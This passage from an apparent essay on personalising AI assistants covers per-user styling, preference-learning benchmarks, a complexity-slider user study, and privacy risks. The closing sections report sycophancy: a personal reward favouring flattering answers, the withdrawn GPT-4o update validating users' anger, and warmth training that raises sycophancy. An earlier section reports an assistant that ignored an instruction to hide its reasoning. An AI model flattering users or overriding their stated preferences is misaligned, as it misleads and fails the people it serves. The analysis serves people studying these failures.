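If developers fit answers to each person, they don't have to choose the groups. Gârbacea proposes "bounded personalization", in which length, tone, format and technical level vary between users while factual accuracy and safety standards stay the same for everyone. Developers could describe a user's preferences in the prompt, train a small set of extra weights for each user, or combine a personal reward with a shared one. Gârbacea argues that the computing demands are manageable, citing a system that serves thousands of these sets of weights from one graphics processor.

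The boundary may be harder to keep than this suggests. In the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, rewarding shorter answers also lowered accuracy, so a change that looks purely stylistic can affect a quality that should stay the same for all users. A model that writes briefly on request may not have this problem, but developers would need to check.

Learning preferences from ordinary use has had limited success. The benchmark from Li and colleagues covers 14 preferences about how an assistant behaves, such as how much it explains and when it asks before acting. Its simulated users are based on disguised television characters. Assistants without memory chose the setting a user preferred 49.6% of the time, compared with 45.2% for random guessing. Keeping notes in files raised this to 59.2%, while the three systems that searched past conversations stayed at about 50%.

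The searches mostly retrieved what had happened in earlier sessions rather than the user's preferences. A relevant preference appeared in only 7 of the 334 cases examined, compared with 60 of 111 for the file system. In two cases the researchers traced in detail, all the systems had stored the user's objection, but only the file system showed it to the assistant. However, when a user's preferences at work and at home differed, the file system applied one preference to both settings in 26.9% of cases.

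Li and colleagues also told the assistants exactly which setting the user wanted. For 25 of the 30 settings, 95% of replies then followed a correctly chosen setting well. For the other five, which included terse answers, hidden reasoning and few alternatives, the assistants chose the right setting 96% of the time. But only 59% of all their replies for these settings followed it well, up from 24% without the information. One assistant chose to hide its reasoning and then added a section headed "Why that day:" with three reasons.

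These failures fit the hypothesis, because the assistants often said more than the user wanted. But they also sometimes asked too few questions and guessed at missing facts, so their defaults were not simply more thorough. The researchers used a model to judge the replies. The results show that a default can persist after a clear instruction, but they don't show that preference training created it, because the researchers tested finished models.

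Remembering more about a user does not guarantee a better fit either. In *LikeBench* (Rahman, Sun and colleagues, 2025), simulated users rated replies on seven qualities, including length, formality and how well the explanation suited their knowledge. They scored DeepSeek R1 28% higher than Qwen3, although DeepSeek R1 recalled 17 facts per user with 86% accuracy and Qwen3 recalled 43 with 93% accuracy. Most of the models tested improved little, if at all, as the conversations went on.

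### Letting users set the style

Developers can also let users control the complexity of answers directly. Panigrahi and August (2026), in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, built a chat interface with a slider that switched each answer between five levels of complexity. Sixteen people used it and an ordinary chat interface to explore scientific topics that were new to them. Thirteen valued the flexibility, and thirteen found the complexity of the ordinary chatbot's answers inconsistent.

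In the ordinary interface, seven participants described the level they wanted in follow-up messages. Four of them had not yet seen the slider, so it had not given them the idea. This is evidence that a default can create extra work for users, and that a simple control may reduce it. But most participants worked or studied at universities, and the study did not compare how well people understood the answers, so it can't show whether the slider would help people who find it hard to describe what they need.

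The models were not very good at producing the levels. Ten participants wanted the levels to be more distinct. In a separate test with 98 scientific questions, Panigrahi and August checked whether each step up the scale increased the amount of jargon. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, increased it at all four steps for 46% of questions. The test is strict, since coin tosses would pass it only about 6% of the time, but for many questions, moving the slider up made the answer less technical at least once.

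Length was much easier to control. DeepSeek-V3.1 lengthened its answers at every step for 99% of questions. Some of the longer answers were simpler because the extra words explained the same ideas. A setting that changes only length could therefore remove the explanation that a struggling reader needs.

Written instructions, such as ChatGPT's custom instructions, let users specify more than a slider does, but users have to know what is wrong with the current answers and put it into words. The job-seekers who blamed themselves for a chatbot's poor replies would probably not have thought to change a setting. A visible control on each answer requires less of users, because they can try another version and see whether it is easier to follow.

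### Privacy and flattery

Personalisation requires information about the user, and Gârbacea warns that even harmless-looking preferences can reveal health, finances or political views. Users reveal less with a setting that describes the answer they want, such as "Use short paragraphs and define technical terms", than with one that says "I have dyslexia". Such settings also give the model less opportunity to stereotype, as models did when users said they were autistic. If the assistant learned preferences from past conversations, users would still have to trust the company with a record of their choices.

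A personal reward makes flattery harder to avoid because it removes the influence of people who disagree with the user. Suppose 30% of raters hold a mistaken belief and prefer answers that confirm it, while the other 70% prefer a correction. A reward trained on the pooled data would score the correction higher. A reward trained only on the choices of someone who holds the belief would favour the flattering answer. Pooling does not prevent this when most raters share the mistake.

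Measures of satisfaction would not catch the problem. One of the seven qualities in the benchmark by Rahman and colleagues is whether a reply matches the user's emotional state. A model could do well on that by validating someone's anger, as the withdrawn GPT-4o update did. Lamparth and colleagues also cite research by Ibrahim and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) on how training models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy. A warm style that a user selects in the settings may not have the same effect as one produced by training, but it should also be tested for accuracy and sycophancy.

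These objections are weakest for settings that control length, format and vocabulary, and strongest for systems that learn from whatever a user approves of. Developers could offer the settings while judging accuracy and sycophancy by the same standard for everyone. They would need to test each setting separately, because an assistant that is accurate by default could still be wrong more often for people who choose short answers.
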